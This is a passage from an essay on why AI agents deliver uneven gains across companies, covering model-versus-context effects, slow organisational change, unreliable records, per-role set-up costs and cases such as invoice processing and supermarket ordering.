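Better context alone adds 9 points, a new model alone adds 9, and the two together add 31. Whichever comes second appears to add 22 points, so a company that improves its context first will give the new model too much credit.

Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from that of the harness and notes by running February's model with August's harness and notes, and August's model with February's, on the same projects. The test would still be confounded if Anthropic trains its models on tasks that resemble its own research, because the weights would already contain some of what a newcomer would have to learn there. A wholesaler using the same model would not get that benefit, because Anthropic did not train it on wholesalers'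 reports.

Even at Anthropic, output has probably grown much less than the amount of code. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher there gets done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate. Research also involves deciding what is worth trying, which is harder to check than code and depends more on judgement.

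### When the organisation is the slow part

A company may have to do more than supply information. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On a smaller scale, the company gains little from an agent that finishes the wholesaler's report in ten minutes if the director looks at the report only at the monthly meeting.

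The cases that Pereira and colleagues collected give this view considerable support. One technology company rebuilt its customer support around AI in six months, while a large bank says the same kind of project takes it several years. A model that learned from experience would not have got the bank's risk department to agree any sooner. A translation company's first attempt to use AI in recruiting failed partly because it automated a process that didn't work. For the second attempt, the company mapped the whole process and fixed it, then built the system in about a month.

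Organisational change therefore best explains why two companies get such different results from similar models, but it doesn't explain well why results improve at a company that hasn't changed much, as may have happened with METR's returning developers. It also doesn't apply to Patel, who had nobody to persuade.

Kapoor and colleagues also see limits in the models themselves. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. A company that accepted their whole argument would reorganise its work and still expect to need people for the open-ended parts.

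### Records that disagree

Even if a company is willing to give an agent all its records, some may be too unreliable to use, such as outdated price lists. A software executive told Pereira and colleagues that most customers don't maintain their knowledge bases. A logistics company that wanted AI to process its invoices found 750 templates, most of them repetitive, that nobody had ever reviewed.

OpenAI's agent copes with this partly because the program that produces a table determines what is in it, so the agent can check. OpenAI also rebuilds its descriptions of the tables every day. Most business rules have no such definitive source. If the handbook gives regular customers a 10% discount and an email from May says 15%, the agent has to determine whether the person who wrote the email was allowed to change the rule. An employee would ask around and would probably remember the answer.

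Saved corrections also go out of date, and an old one in OpenAI's shared memory could mislead everyone who uses the agent. Someone has to notice and edit it, so supplying context takes ongoing work.

### Setting up each role

To get the system working, the logistics company's experts checked thousands of invoices the AI had processed, on top of their normal jobs, and explained every mistake. After eight weeks, the system was 85% accurate, and the company needed two people for the work instead of seven. It receives more than 100,000 invoices a year, so if the accuracy figure is per invoice, the system still gets around 15,000 wrong. The company's president was content with 80%, since the aim was to save money and clear the backlog. An agent can evidently be worth its cost even if it performs much worse than a careful employee.

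But invoices are one process. Another logistics executive compared the method to a layered cake, in which the company documents one process, builds that part of the agent and then starts on the next. If the shared systems cost F, each role costs a further R to set up, and the company sets up k roles, the average cost per role is

F/k + R

Suppose the shared work, F, takes 1,000 hours and the work specific to each role, R, takes 200. One role then takes 1,200 hours, ten take 300 hours each, and a hundred take 210 each. With enough roles, each one's share of F becomes negligible, but each still needs its own 200 hours. One technology company built an assistant for its sales staff in months because it already had a platform from its customer-support project, but it still had to teach the assistant about sales.

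New employees cost a company months of wages while they learn, so 200 hours of set-up may be worthwhile, especially if the company can then run fifty copies of the agent. It is less worthwhile for a role that only one person fills, such as Patel's video editor. The set-up time also falls as AI does more of the set-up itself. At OpenAI, Codex already works out what the tables contain by reading the code. R would be very small for an agent that could also find the right records in an unfamiliar company, interview the staff and keep its own notes current. But that agent would be doing what a good new employee does in the first few months, and the improvement would come at least as much from a more capable model as from the company's own integration work.

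### Doing without the buyer's instincts

Some knowledge can't be recorded because the person who has it can't put it into words, but a company can sometimes do without it. Pereira and colleagues describe a supermarket chain with about two dozen stores, where a buyer ordered stock using gut feeling, relationships with suppliers and whatever figures were available. The chain replaced the buyer with a system that forecasts the sales of each product in each store and places the orders. The project leader reported that waste fell by 40% and empty shelves by 80%. The sales records were a better guide than the buyer's instincts, so nobody had to put those instincts into words.

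This works when results arrive quickly and are easy to count, as with milk sales and spoilage, but marketing is harder. A financial services company had AI produce its campaigns and cut the time to launch one from seven weeks to six hours. People still refine about 20% of the work, because a mistake could reach millions of customers and the company can't yet rely on the AI to get the last part right.
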